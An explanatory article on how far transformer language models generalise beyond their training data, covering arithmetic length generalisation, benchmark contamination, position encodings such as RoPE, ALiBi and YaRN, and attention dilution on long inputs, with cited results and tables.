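# How well transformers generalise beyond their training data: longer inputs, new tasks and reasoning

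## What it means for a transformer to go beyond its training data

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, through layers of attention and small feed-forward networks. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and so are many robot controllers. Engineers train a transformer on a large set of examples, its training data, and then use it on inputs, most of which differ from those examples in some way. Generalisation means responding correctly to those new inputs. Researchers still disagree about how far transformers generalise, even though the systems have improved. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes both a critique by Apple researchers, who called the models' apparent thinking an illusion, and a famous open problem in mathematics that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026.

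### From text to prediction

Before the network runs, a program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. These tokens may not match units of meaning. According to *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5's tokeniser splits a string of digits into groups of three from the left, so 1234 becomes "123" and "4". The network then looks up each token's embedding, which is a learned list of numbers. The original transformer, built for translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), used embeddings of 512 numbers.

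Each layer then updates these lists in two steps. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network processes each token separately. Attention is a weighted average. Three learned matrices turn the vector of token $i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

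$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key. Dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing with the size of the vectors; large scores would push softmax into a region where training has almost no gradient to work with. With all queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, the same operation reads

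$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The condition $j \le i$ in the first version is a mask that lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. This mask is standard in models that generate text. Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel (eight in the original model).

The formula does not depend on a token's position. Swapping two earlier tokens leaves the weighted average unchanged, so a single layer could not distinguish 12 from 21. A transformer therefore needs a position encoding, which marks each token's place. Vaswani and colleagues added sine and cosine waves to the embeddings, and many later models use rotary encoding.

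After the last layer, the network converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the training text. To generate text, a program picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the network again. The training objective does not require the network to learn a general rule, and many settings of the weights fit the same training text about equally well but make different predictions on other text. Inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture and its training method to produce some of these settings rather than others.

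In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights (its adjustable parameters). Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it at scale in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They used GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, and typically included 10 to 100 examples in each prompt. They deliberately chose terms that leave open whether the model learns a task from the examples or recognises one it met in training.

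A chain of thought is the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. For a sum, these could be the column totals and carries. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next, so the text works as scratch paper. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding whole outputs, for example when the final answer is correct. According to *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025), developers used it, among other methods, to make OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 write a chain of thought before every answer.

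### Four ways to make addition unfamiliar

The training distribution is the range and frequency of inputs a model was trained on. The term "out-of-distribution" means little unless it is clear what differs from that distribution. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviews 449 papers on generalisation and classifies the differences using the identity $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$. The inputs $x$ can change, the correct output $y$ for a given input can change, or both can change.

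**Longer inputs.** Train a model on numbers of up to 15 digits and test it on 20. The rule is the same and only the inputs have moved. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, ran exactly this test on T5, a pretrained Google language model, counting an answer as right only if every digit matched. Versions with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters all scored zero. (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give the range as 50 million to 3 billion; the original names these three sizes.)

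The result is not absolute. The 3-billion-parameter model, trained on numbers of up to 50 digits, got 98.8% of 60-digit additions right. On the same test, the 220-million-parameter model got 86.2% and the 770-million-parameter model only 44.2%, so accuracy did not rise steadily with model size. More training data did not help much either. A 770-million-parameter model trained on up to 30 digits scored between 20% and 50% at 60 digits, whether it had seen 100,000 examples or 10 million.

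The format marked every digit with its power of ten. In one wrong answer to a 60-digit problem, the model wrote the markers correctly down to $10^{38}$, then jumped to $10^{27}$ and continued correctly to the end, which shortened the number in the middle. The model lacked length generalisation, the ability to answer correctly on inputs longer than any in training.

**New combinations of known parts.** Compositional generalisation is success on new arrangements of familiar parts. For example, the training sums might include many carries and many columns that add up to nine, but never a carry into a row of nines, as in 4999 + 3. This sum is hard for a model that writes from left to right, because the first digit of the answer, 5002, depends on the last column. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) attributes errors in smaller models, on sums of several three-digit numbers, to a failure to anticipate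 such chains of carries.

**A new task.** *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested whether skill at two-digit addition in base ten carries over to bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base ten but 111 in base eight. In the terms of Hupkes and colleagues, the correct output has changed for the same input, and no one can sensibly mark the answer unless the change is stated. Adding "in base eight" to the prompt makes this a change of input instead. How new the task is then depends partly on how often the training data included sums with the base stated.

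**Changed surface details.** De Leeuw and colleagues gave each model a dictionary that renamed the digits and signs, followed by a sum in the new notation. One dictionary turned "34825 + 6071 =" into "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3 always recognised that there was a sum to do. The two models trained to write a chain of thought, o1 and R1, sometimes did not. With the most misleading sentences, o1 sometimes answered the literal question instead, and R1 also lost track of the task in other ways. The test was small, with five sums at each level of difficulty and ten repeats, and all four models are now old. Unlike an ordinary arithmetic test, though, it separates knowing how to add from coping with a strange presentation.

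### Recall, interpolation and rules

Memorisation is answering by reproducing stored training items or close variants of them. GPT-3 may have done this when adding large numbers. It correctly answered 99999999 for 12345678 + 87654321, but gave the same answer when the last digit of the second number was dropped, making the sum 12345678 + 8765432. The correct answer is 21111110. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) suggests that this may be because the first sum is common on the internet and the second is not. However, GPT-3 cannot have relied only on stored sums, because when Brown and colleagues searched its training data for 2,000 three-digit additions from their test, they found only 17.

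Interpolation means answering a new case by blending what worked for similar training cases. (Nogueira and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any test within the trained range of lengths.) Blending works well where similar inputs have similar outputs. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, chose binary arithmetic because it breaks that condition. For example, 0110 + 0001 is 0111, but 0111 + 0001 is 1000, so changing one digit of the input changes every digit of the answer. Following a rule means carrying out a procedure that gives the right answer for every input of a given kind, however far it is from the training data.

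Any of the three can produce a correct answer, such as 226 − 68 = 158. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated where such answers come from in Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta. They replaced the activity of individual neurons with activity recorded on a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. About 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic. Many of them responded to a crude pattern. One, for example, became active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raised the score of every answer in that range. Enough neurons with overlapping patterns together give 158 the highest score. The researchers call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics", and it differs from both a lookup table and the column method taught in school. They only tested numbers up to 1,000,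 each a single token, so the finding does not show how models handle long sums.

High scores do not prove that a transformer generalises either. In experiments by Nogueira and colleagues, accuracy within the trained lengths always reached 100%, but accuracy on longer numbers began to fall after some point in training, so a perfect score did not guarantee similar performance on numbers five digits longer.

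Wrong answers are ambiguous too, though this gets less attention, because a falling score alone does not show whether a model lacks a procedure or executes one unreliably. Bie and colleagues found that many errors on long sums occur when the model carries wrongly at a "close carry", a column that adds up to nine or ten. For several models these errors look nearly independent. If the chance of a slip at each close carry is $p$ and the problem has $n$ of them, the chance of a correct answer is $(1-p)^n$. Numbers of about 75 digits have about 15 close carries, so a slip rate of 2% would make about a quarter of the answers wrong. A person who used the proper method but occasionally slipped would produce much the same curve. Bie and colleagues conclude that the models have found no reliable implementation of addition, which seems right, but the models may still have a procedure that they execute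 unreliably.

Better evidence comes from how accuracy varies over many inputs. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) found that models did better on sums whose numbers occurred more often in the training corpus. The rule for addition is the same for all numbers, so this pattern is evidence that the models were not purely following the rule. Some memorisation is still useful. Long addition requires remembering single-digit sums, and *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) starts from the observation that many realistic tasks require both remembered facts and general rules.

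### When is a test item new?

Addition is an unusually convenient way to test whether a model can go beyond its training data. There are about $8 \times 10^{39}$ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so a randomly drawn pair is almost certainly absent from any corpus. But each column of the sum is one of only 200 cases (ten digits by ten digits, with or without an incoming carry), and a model has surely seen them all, so only their combination is new.

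Most tasks lack this kind of record of what the training data contain. Hupkes and colleagues use the category "assumed shift" for studies that assume test data differ from training data without checking, often because the training data are not public.

Training data can contain solutions to test problems in wording that standard filters miss. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for passages that share hardly any wording with a test problem but teach its solution. They covered 1% of the pretraining text and all of the later training data. They found at least one such passage for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Developers filter training data for contamination,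 the general term for test items or near copies of them in that data, mostly by matching strings of text. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs of test problems and matching passages.

The same group then trained Olmo 3 on equivalents of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the other half. The gain on the other half goes beyond recall in the narrow sense. Accuracy did not improve on a related set of detective puzzles, so Spiesberger and colleagues call the effect shallow generalisation. That comparison is weakened by the fact that Olmo 3 scored near chance on the detective puzzles before this training.

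When training data is secret, researchers have to infer from a model's behaviour what it has seen. One method hides an answer option in a multiple-choice question and checks whether the model can fill it in. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports, in its survey of earlier work, that leading commercial models reconstruct missing options from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, far more often than chance. Another method is to create test items that are unlikely to have been written down before. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) compared well-known openings with positions made by placing pieces at random on the board. The same rules of movement apply in both, but the models proposed illegal moves much more often in the random positions.

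### Model and system

People who use "an AI" rarely use a bare transformer. They use a model inside a harness, the software that feeds it input, stores its notes and runs its tools. How well the bare model generalises and how well it does with a harness are separate questions, and addition again gives the clearest example. Bie and colleagues asked several models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers, each one to 100 digits long, and to write only the answer. They set 100 problems at each length. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, except when Gemini 2.5 Pro had code execution switched on. It then usually wrote a short Python script and copied out the result, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying.

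When a transformer adds 80-digit numbers by writing a Python program, the system as a whole solves the length problem, but Python does the carrying. The transformer recognises the sum and writes the program, which is a real ability but a different one from adding the numbers itself. Stored notes have a similar effect, because a harness can split a long job into pieces that each fall within the lengths the model saw in training.

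Repeated attempts raise the chance of getting at least one correct answer. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $q$, then at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^k$, which is 88% for $q = 0.1$ and $k = 20$. The extra attempts are useful only if something, such as a test suite or a proof checker, can identify the correct one, and many tasks have no such checker.

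## How token positions are encoded, and why unseen positions cause failure

An input longer than any used in training has tokens at positions the transformer was not trained on. Whether the transformer still works at those positions depends first on how it encodes position, and it can fail abruptly. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA, a language model that Meta built for inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. At twice that length, it predicted text about as badly as an untrained network.

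### Order from the mask alone

Attention by itself ignores word order, and adding layers does not help without a mask that hides later tokens. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, tested this on a model that fills in hidden words and lets each token attend to both sides. They measured perplexity, where lower is better and a score of 4 means the predictions are as uncertain as an even choice among four tokens. The model's perplexity was about 4 with a position encoding and 147 without one.

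Models that generate text do much better, because their mask stops tokens from attending to later ones. In the input 12, the token 1 draws only on itself, while the token 2 draws on both. In 21, the token 2 draws only on itself, while the token 1 draws on both. The two orders therefore produce different vectors after one layer, and a second layer can use the difference.

A start token at the beginning of every input allows more than that. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly, and the start token has the value 1 while all others have 0. The head's output at the $t$-th token is then $1/t$, which is enough to determine the token's position. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues proved in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) that a first layer can recover absolute positions in this kind of model and that later layers can turn them into relative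 distances. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) found position information even in a masked transformer with random weights, so some of the signal comes from the architecture rather than from training.

The count is a weak signal, though. Between the 10th and 11th tokens, $1/t$ changes by about 0.009, but between the 1,000th and 1,001st it changes by about 0.000001. This is consistent with a result from Haviv and colleagues, who trained a small network to predict positions from the vectors of such a model. Its predictions were good near the start of the text and less precise further on. Leaving out the encoding makes little difference to ordinary prediction, as their 1.3-billion-parameter text generator reached a perplexity of 13.10 without any encoding and 13.05 with learned positions.

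### Tables, waves and penalties

The most direct encoding, used in GPT-3, is a table with one learned vector per position, which the model adds to the token's embedding. A table with 1,024 rows has no entry for token 1,025, so the model cannot take longer inputs. The original transformer's sine and cosine waves have a value at every position. They barely carry over to longer inputs, though Vaswani and colleagues speculated that they might. In *Train Short, Test Long*, Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) trained a model with these waves on inputs of 512 tokens. Its predictions kept improving for 20 extra tokens, held steady up to 50 and then got worse. Rotary encoding worked for 200 extra tokens. T5's relative bias adds a learned number to each attention score according to the distance between tokens, with the same number for all far distances. It worked for 600 extra tokens but at least doubled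 the training time.

Press and colleagues then proposed ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which has no position vectors and nothing to learn. It subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to distance:

$$a_{ij} \propto \exp\big(q_i \cdot k_j - m\,(i-j)\big)$$

The slope $m$ differs between heads. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. Perplexity was best at around twice the training length and stayed good at 10,000 tokens.

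The slopes suggest how ALiBi does this. Even in the head with the gentlest slope, a token 1,000 places back loses 3.9 from its score, which cuts its weight to about 2% of what it would have been. At 10,000 places back the penalty is 39, and almost no weight is left. Good perplexity on a long text therefore does not show that the model uses the far part of it. ALiBi's perplexity also does not always stay low on longer texts. Dai, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *HoPE*, trained small models on 1,024 tokens and tested them up to 6,144. On scientific papers ALiBi's perplexity rose only from 4.82 to 5.01, but on books it rose from 11.95 to 132.80, nearly as bad as the rotary model's 144.13. They attribute the good result to text that mostly needs nearby context. This does not explain the poor result on books, where Press and colleagues had found that ALiBi did well.

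Kazemnejad and colleagues compared several position encodings with using none, which researchers call NoPE. They trained models of 107 million parameters from scratch on ten tasks such as copying, sorting and addition, mostly with lengths up to 20, and tested them on lengths up to 40. NoPE ranked first overall and T5's bias second. ALiBi came in the middle, and the rotary and sine-wave models did poorly.

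*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) reports nearly the opposite, with absolute positions ahead of NoPE. It attributes the difference to the fact that Kazemnejad and colleagues' absolute-position models were never trained on the later positions, while its own models were trained on all of them. Short inputs can cover every position in training if each input's numbering starts at a random point. If this explanation is right, the earlier ranking reflects untrained positions at least as much as the merits of each scheme.

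NoPE also has a length limit. In *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024), a 1.1-billion-parameter NoPE model matched a rotary one up to the training length of 2,048 tokens. Beyond that it degraded less, but it still failed eventually. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) traces such failures to the position signals that the model computes internally. Past the training length, these signals also leave the range they had in training, and the attention pattern collapses.

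### Rotary encoding and its unseen angles

Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, is the usual choice in current language models. It splits a query or key with $d$ entries into $d/2$ pairs and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. At position $p$ it turns pair $j$ by the angle $p\,\theta_j$, where

$$\theta_j = b^{-2j/d}, \qquad j = 0, 1, \dots, d/2 - 1$$

and the base $b$ was originally 10,000. For a single pair the turn is multiplication by the matrix

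$$R_p = \begin{pmatrix} \cos p\theta & -\sin p\theta \\ \sin p\theta & \cos p\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

The score between a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ is then

$$(R_m q)^\top (R_n k) = q^\top R_m^\top R_n\, k = q^\top R_{n-m}\, k$$

The last step holds because transposing a rotation reverses it, so the two matrices together turn the key by $n\theta$ and back by $m\theta$. Only the difference $n-m$ remains. Summed over all pairs, with $\varphi_j$ for the angle from key to query before any turning, the score at distance $s = m-n$ is

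$$S(s) = \sum_j |q_j|\,|k_j| \cos(s\,\theta_j + \varphi_j)$$

A scheme that depends only on distance does not automatically carry over to longer inputs, because they also contain longer distances. In a model with 128-entry heads, base 10,000 and training inputs of 4,096 tokens, the fastest of the 64 pairs turns one radian per token and completes about 650 turns during a training input. The slowest turns $10{,}000^{-126/128} \approx 0.000115$ radians per token, so it turns only 0.47 radians, or 27 degrees, over 4,096 tokens. At 32,768 tokens it reaches 3.8 radians, an angle that never occurred in training. Eighteen of the 64 pairs do not complete one turn within 4,096 tokens, and all of them reach new angles on the longer input.

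Over the trained distances, the cosine of the slowest pair's rotation angle stays between 0.89 and 1. Beyond about 13,600 tokens it becomes negative, so when the query and key point the same way, the pair lowers the attention score instead of raising it. In *Beyond Real*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) attribute the failure to these negative values. Their fix, RoPE++, adds a second set of attention heads with the query rotated by 90 degrees, which exposes the slow pairs to both positive and negative values during training.

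Chen and colleagues give a more general reason. The score formula is a sum of many waves, which can fit almost any curve, so scores could stay small over the trained range and become very large outside it. When they fitted the formula to random points between distances 0 and 2,048, the curve stayed roughly between −1 and 1 in that range but exceeded 8,000 further out. The curve was not measured inside LLaMA, so it shows only what the formula permits. It is consistent, though, with the model failing on a question at position 3,000 even when the evidence is only 100 tokens earlier, at position 2,900. Attention weights sum to one, so a few huge scores for distant tokens would take weight away from nearby ones.

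### Squeezing positions into the trained range

Chen and colleagues' fix, position interpolation, divides every position by a constant before the rotation. In the example above, dividing by 8 turns position 32,768 into 4,096, which returns the slowest pair's angle to 0.47 radians. The rotation formula accepts fractional positions, so nothing else in the model has to change.

At 8,192 tokens, interpolation alone cut the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's perplexity from above 1,000 to below 20. Training the interpolated model on long text for 1,000 steps lowered it to 6.95, better than the original model's 7.20 at 2,048 tokens. Without interpolation, more than 10,000 steps of training on long text extended the usable window only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens.

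Interpolation also slows the fast pairs unnecessarily. The fastest pair in the example now turns an eighth of a radian per token, so neighbouring tokens look more alike. In *YaRN*, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) argue that models use the fast pairs to order nearby tokens, and report that outputs start to degrade once the factor passes about 8. Chen and colleagues found perplexity still improving at a factor of 16, with a slight loss on short inputs (7.23 against 7.20), but perplexity may be too coarse a measure to show this degradation.

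YaRN treats each pair according to the number of turns $r$ it completes within the trained length $L$:

$$r_j = \frac{L\,\theta_j}{2\pi}, \qquad \theta_j' = \big(1-\gamma(r_j)\big)\frac{\theta_j}{s} + \gamma(r_j)\,\theta_j$$

Here $s$ is the extension factor. The ramp $\gamma$ is 0 for pairs that make less than one turn, 1 for pairs that make more than 32, and rises linearly in between. Peng and colleagues recommend these limits for Llama models. In the running example, this leaves the 21 fastest pairs unchanged, slows the 18 slowest by the full factor of 8, and slows the 25 in the middle by smaller factors. YaRN also multiplies all scores by a constant, about 1.46 for a factor of 8, to counteract the thinning of attention weights on long inputs. It extended Llama 2 models to 128K tokens (K stands for 1,024) with further training on less than about 0.1% as much data as the original training.

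YaRN preserves the order of close neighbours, but the slow and middle pairs still lose resolution, even on short inputs. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues, 2026) compared SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, with and without YaRN on tasks that require learning from many examples in the prompt. YaRN lowered the score from 54.5 to 48.1 at 8K tokens and from 78.2 to 76.9 at 64K. At 128K, the unmodified model's score fell to 4.6, while the model with YaRN scored 83.3.

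### Reversed preferences and blurred neighbours

Besides the problem of unseen angles, RoPE has two failures that stem from the rotations themselves, which Wu, Du and Peng (2026) analyse in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope*. In the first, which they call semantic reversal, changing the distance to two keys can change which one scores higher, even though the query and keys stay the same. For a query about a country, the key "France" might score higher than the key "chair" when both are at distance zero, but lower when both are at some other distance $s$. The margin $D(s) = S_{\text{France}}(s) - S_{\text{chair}}(s)$ is then positive at $s = 0$ and negative at the new distance.

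The second is positional insensitivity, in which moving a key by one token hardly changes its score. They measure it with

$$g(s) = \frac{|S(s+1) - S(s)|}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

where $\lVert z \rVert$ is the combined size of the pairs' contributions, and they count a failure when $g$ falls below a chosen threshold. This hurts tasks such as finding the item just before or after a given one.

Fixing one failure tends to worsen the other. In Llama 3, whose base is 500,000, the fastest pair rotates more than 5,200 times over 32,768 tokens, while the slowest completes about a hundredth of a turn. Fast pairs distinguish neighbouring tokens, but at long distances their contribution resembles random noise and can change which of two keys scores higher. Slow pairs keep that ranking stable but barely change when a token moves by one position. Wu and colleagues derive a length beyond which a given comparison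 between two keys must suffer one failure or the other. The theorem covers a single attention head under specific conditions. It doesn't limit a whole model's context length, because a model has many heads that can divide the work.

They also tried a remedy on 49 long-context task settings. For each setting, they estimated which failure was the bigger risk, then weakened, froze or strengthened the fast pairs in selected heads accordingly. Reasoning tasks were more prone to reversal, and tasks with several items to retrieve were more prone to insensitivity. Accuracy rose by up to 20 percentage points on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and by up to 25 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These figures overstate what a user would gain, because they are the best results over several strengths, chosen using the same test examples. Even with the strength chosen this way, about a third of the settings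 did not improve.

Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, found a similar trade-off in small models trained on artificial languages. When the answer depended on the symbol just before, RoPE stayed perfect up to greater lengths than NoPE for six of the seven base values they tried. When it depended on whether a symbol had occurred anywhere earlier, RoPE did worse than NoPE for all seven. They conclude that RoPE favours nearby tokens, which can make it harder to attend to distant ones.

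### Repairs that adapt to the input

Interpolation and YaRN usually apply a fixed factor, whatever the length of the input. Jet-Long, which Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jet-Long*, developed at NVIDIA, recomputes it as the input grows and needs no training. Tokens within 2,048 places of each other keep their ordinary rotations. For more distant tokens it replaces position $x$ by

$$f(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{x}{G} \right\rfloor, \qquad G = \max\!\left(1, \left\lceil \frac{L}{w} \right\rceil\right)$$

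where $L$ is now the current input length and $w$ the trained window. Qwen3 base models have a window of 32,768 tokens. With 131,072 tokens $G$ is 4, and tokens 100,000 to 100,003 all count as position 25,000 when a distant query attends to them. With 32,768 tokens or fewer $G$ is 1 and the model runs unchanged.

Tang and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 on RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tasks, at six lengths from 4K to 128K.

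| Method | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified RoPE | 60.93 | 69.94 | 73.13 |
| YaRN | 52.99 | 70.11 | 78.49 |
| Best earlier method | 69.14 | 80.84 | 84.71 |
| Jet-Long | 73.93 | 83.02 | 86.74 |

Jet-Long's average score is 4.79, 2.18 and 2.03 points above that of the best earlier method at the three model sizes. These averages understate its effect on inputs longer than the trained window. Four of the six tested lengths fall inside that window, where Jet-Long changes nothing, so its average gain of about 13 points over unmodified RoPE comes from the other two lengths, where it averages roughly 40 points. YaRN's low score on the smallest model shows how much a fixed factor can reduce performance. On a separate test of question answering from retrieved documents, Jet-Long scored 0.73 points below an older method, Self-Extend, at the smallest size and above it at the other two.

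A more radical option is to never use a new angle. *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (Huo and Li, 2026) restricts most layers to the latest 256 tokens and reuses the same 256 rotations. The remaining layers attend to the whole input and have no position encoding. Huo and Li trained small models on 768 tokens, then hid a five-digit number in a text of 16K tokens and checked whether the model rated it above seven random alternatives. The periodic models chose correctly in 99% to 100% of trials. An otherwise identical model with ordinary RoPE in the short-range layers did so in 13% to 14%, about the rate expected from guessing.

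### How longer training shortens the reach

How well a transformer handles longer inputs depends on its training as well as its position encoding. In October 2026 Vasylenko and colleagues reported that training a transformer for longer can destroy its ability to handle longer inputs. They trained 400-million-parameter models on inputs of 2,048 tokens, using a position scheme designed for extrapolation instead of RoPE, and tested them on RULER at two to four times that length.

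With weight decay, a standard technique that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, scores peaked at around 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then fell until no extrapolation remained. Without it, scores peaked 55% higher, at 44,000 steps, but fell by nearly half by the end of training. Nogueira and colleagues had seen accuracy on longer sums fall in the same way while accuracy at the trained lengths stayed perfect. Vasylenko and colleagues call this overfitting to length, because the model keeps adapting to the one range of lengths it is trained on and gets worse at all others.

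Dropout worked much better when applied after normalisation, the step that rescales each vector to a common size. Dropout sets random entries of a vector to zero during training and enlarges the rest to keep the average the same. This increases the vector's overall size, so when dropout comes before normalisation, as in standard implementations, normalisation shrinks the vector too much. The next layer then trains on inputs that are smaller on average than those it gets in use, when dropout is off. Applying dropout after normalisation removes this mismatch. A variant called VPAD also corrects most of the change in spread. At 44,000 steps, the VPAD model scored 60% higher than the model without weight decay.

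The larger test used a SmolLM3 checkpoint trained on 4K tokens. Vasylenko and colleagues limited its rotary layers to the latest 4K tokens and trained it on another billion tokens. These are its recall scores for a single item hidden in a long text, followed by its average on all of RULER:

| Further training | Recall, 8K | Recall, 16K | Recall, 256K | RULER, 4K | RULER, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
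| Weight decay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 0 |
| No weight decay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 0 |
| Dropout before normalisation | 82.2 | 6.2 | 0 | 76.1 | 0.9 |
| Dropout after normalisation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 74.1 | 25.5 |
| VPAD | 100 | 100 | 99.2 | 77.8 | 27.4 |

The first two rows help narrow down the cause. Recall at 8K is zero even when the rotary layers are limited to 4K tokens, which keeps every rotary distance within the trained range, so unseen angles cannot explain the failure. SmolLM3's other layers have no position encoding, and the position signals they develop on their own are one possible cause.

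Removing weight decay made no difference here, so the evidence against it comes only from the small models. Perfect recall at 64 times the trained length is also a narrow result, because the same model averages only 25.5 on RULER overall at 32K and has lost about nine points at 4K. In the many-example tests, VPAD with length-dependent attention scaling scored 76.2 at 512K tokens, against 57.4 for YaRN. YaRN was ahead at 128K, 83.3 to 74.1, but its model had been trained on about 100 billion further tokens, compared with only 1.5 billion for the VPAD model.

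## What happens to attention as the input grows

A transformer can fail on long inputs even when every position is within the range it was trained on. Attention weights sum to one, so each added token takes some of the weight and leaves less for the relevant tokens. This dilution happens with any position encoding.

### Why the weights thin out

Suppose one token, the target, scores $D$ points above each of the other $n-1$ tokens, which all score the same. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so setting the common score to zero changes nothing. The target then adds $e^D$ to the sum and every other token adds 1, which gives the target the weight

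$$w = \frac{e^D}{e^D + n - 1}$$

With $D = 10$, $e^D$ is about 22,000, so the target gets about 0.96 of the attention weight among a thousand tokens and 0.02 among a million, although its score is the same. Keeping half the weight requires a lead of $D = \ln(n-1)$, which is 6.9 at a thousand tokens and 13.8 at a million.

A trained model's parameters are fixed, so there is a limit to how far one token's attention score can exceed the others. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that, with a finite vocabulary, every head that attends to the whole input must eventually spread its attention out as the input grows. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most $\delta$, no token can get more than $e^\delta/n$ of the attention weight, which goes to zero as the number of tokens $n$ grows. The theorem does not give the length at which this spreading becomes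 a problem. If the target token's score were 20 higher than every other score, it would still get 0.998 of the weight at a million tokens.

A small attention weight is not always harmful. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that dilution need not affect a layer's output. If the other tokens contribute almost nothing, the output is a scaled-down copy of the target's value, and normalisation restores its size. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) reports that normalising the output of attention blocks helps on several algorithmic tasks. But when the other tokens carry information too, normalisation also enlarges their contribution.

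### Dilution in a search task

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dilution in a setup where longer inputs don't introduce unfamiliar positions. They trained a Qwen3 model with 600 million parameters to read a collection of documents and a query, then write the four-digit code of the document that answers the query. Position numbers restart at every document, and the query always begins at position 300. They gave the model 256 documents at a time in training and up to 10,000, or about a million tokens, in tests.

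At layer 19 of 28, around where the model determines the first digit, they split the attention output into the part from the right document and the rest. The table gives that document's share and the percentage of MS MARCO web-search queries each method answered correctly. The dense retriever, built from the same Qwen3 model, turns each document into a single vector and selects the one closest to the query, so it has no softmax over the collection.

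| Documents | Share of output | Unmodified | Scores scaled by log n | Shortlist of 256 | Dense retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 95.8 | 95.5 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 75.2 | 74.5 | 74.5 | 75.2 |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 43.8 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 52.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 18.8 | 33.8 | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 16.5 | 18.8 | 20.2 |

The last column is a baseline for the others, because larger collections contain more near misses, which make the search harder for any method. The dense retriever drops to 20.2 without any dilution. Up to 1,000 documents, the unmodified transformer does just as well as the retriever, even though the right document's share of attention has started to fall. Dilution can account for the gap that opens beyond 1,000 documents and reaches 20 points at 10,000.

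The total size of the attention output fell by only about 36% across these tests, so material from wrong documents had replaced most of the right document's lost contribution. At 5,000 documents, the model answered 18.8% of queries correctly, but at least one of the layer's 16 heads still ranked the right document first for 33% of them. At 10,000 documents, this happened for only 8% of queries. By then the attention scores themselves had deteriorated, which is a separate problem from dividing by a larger sum.

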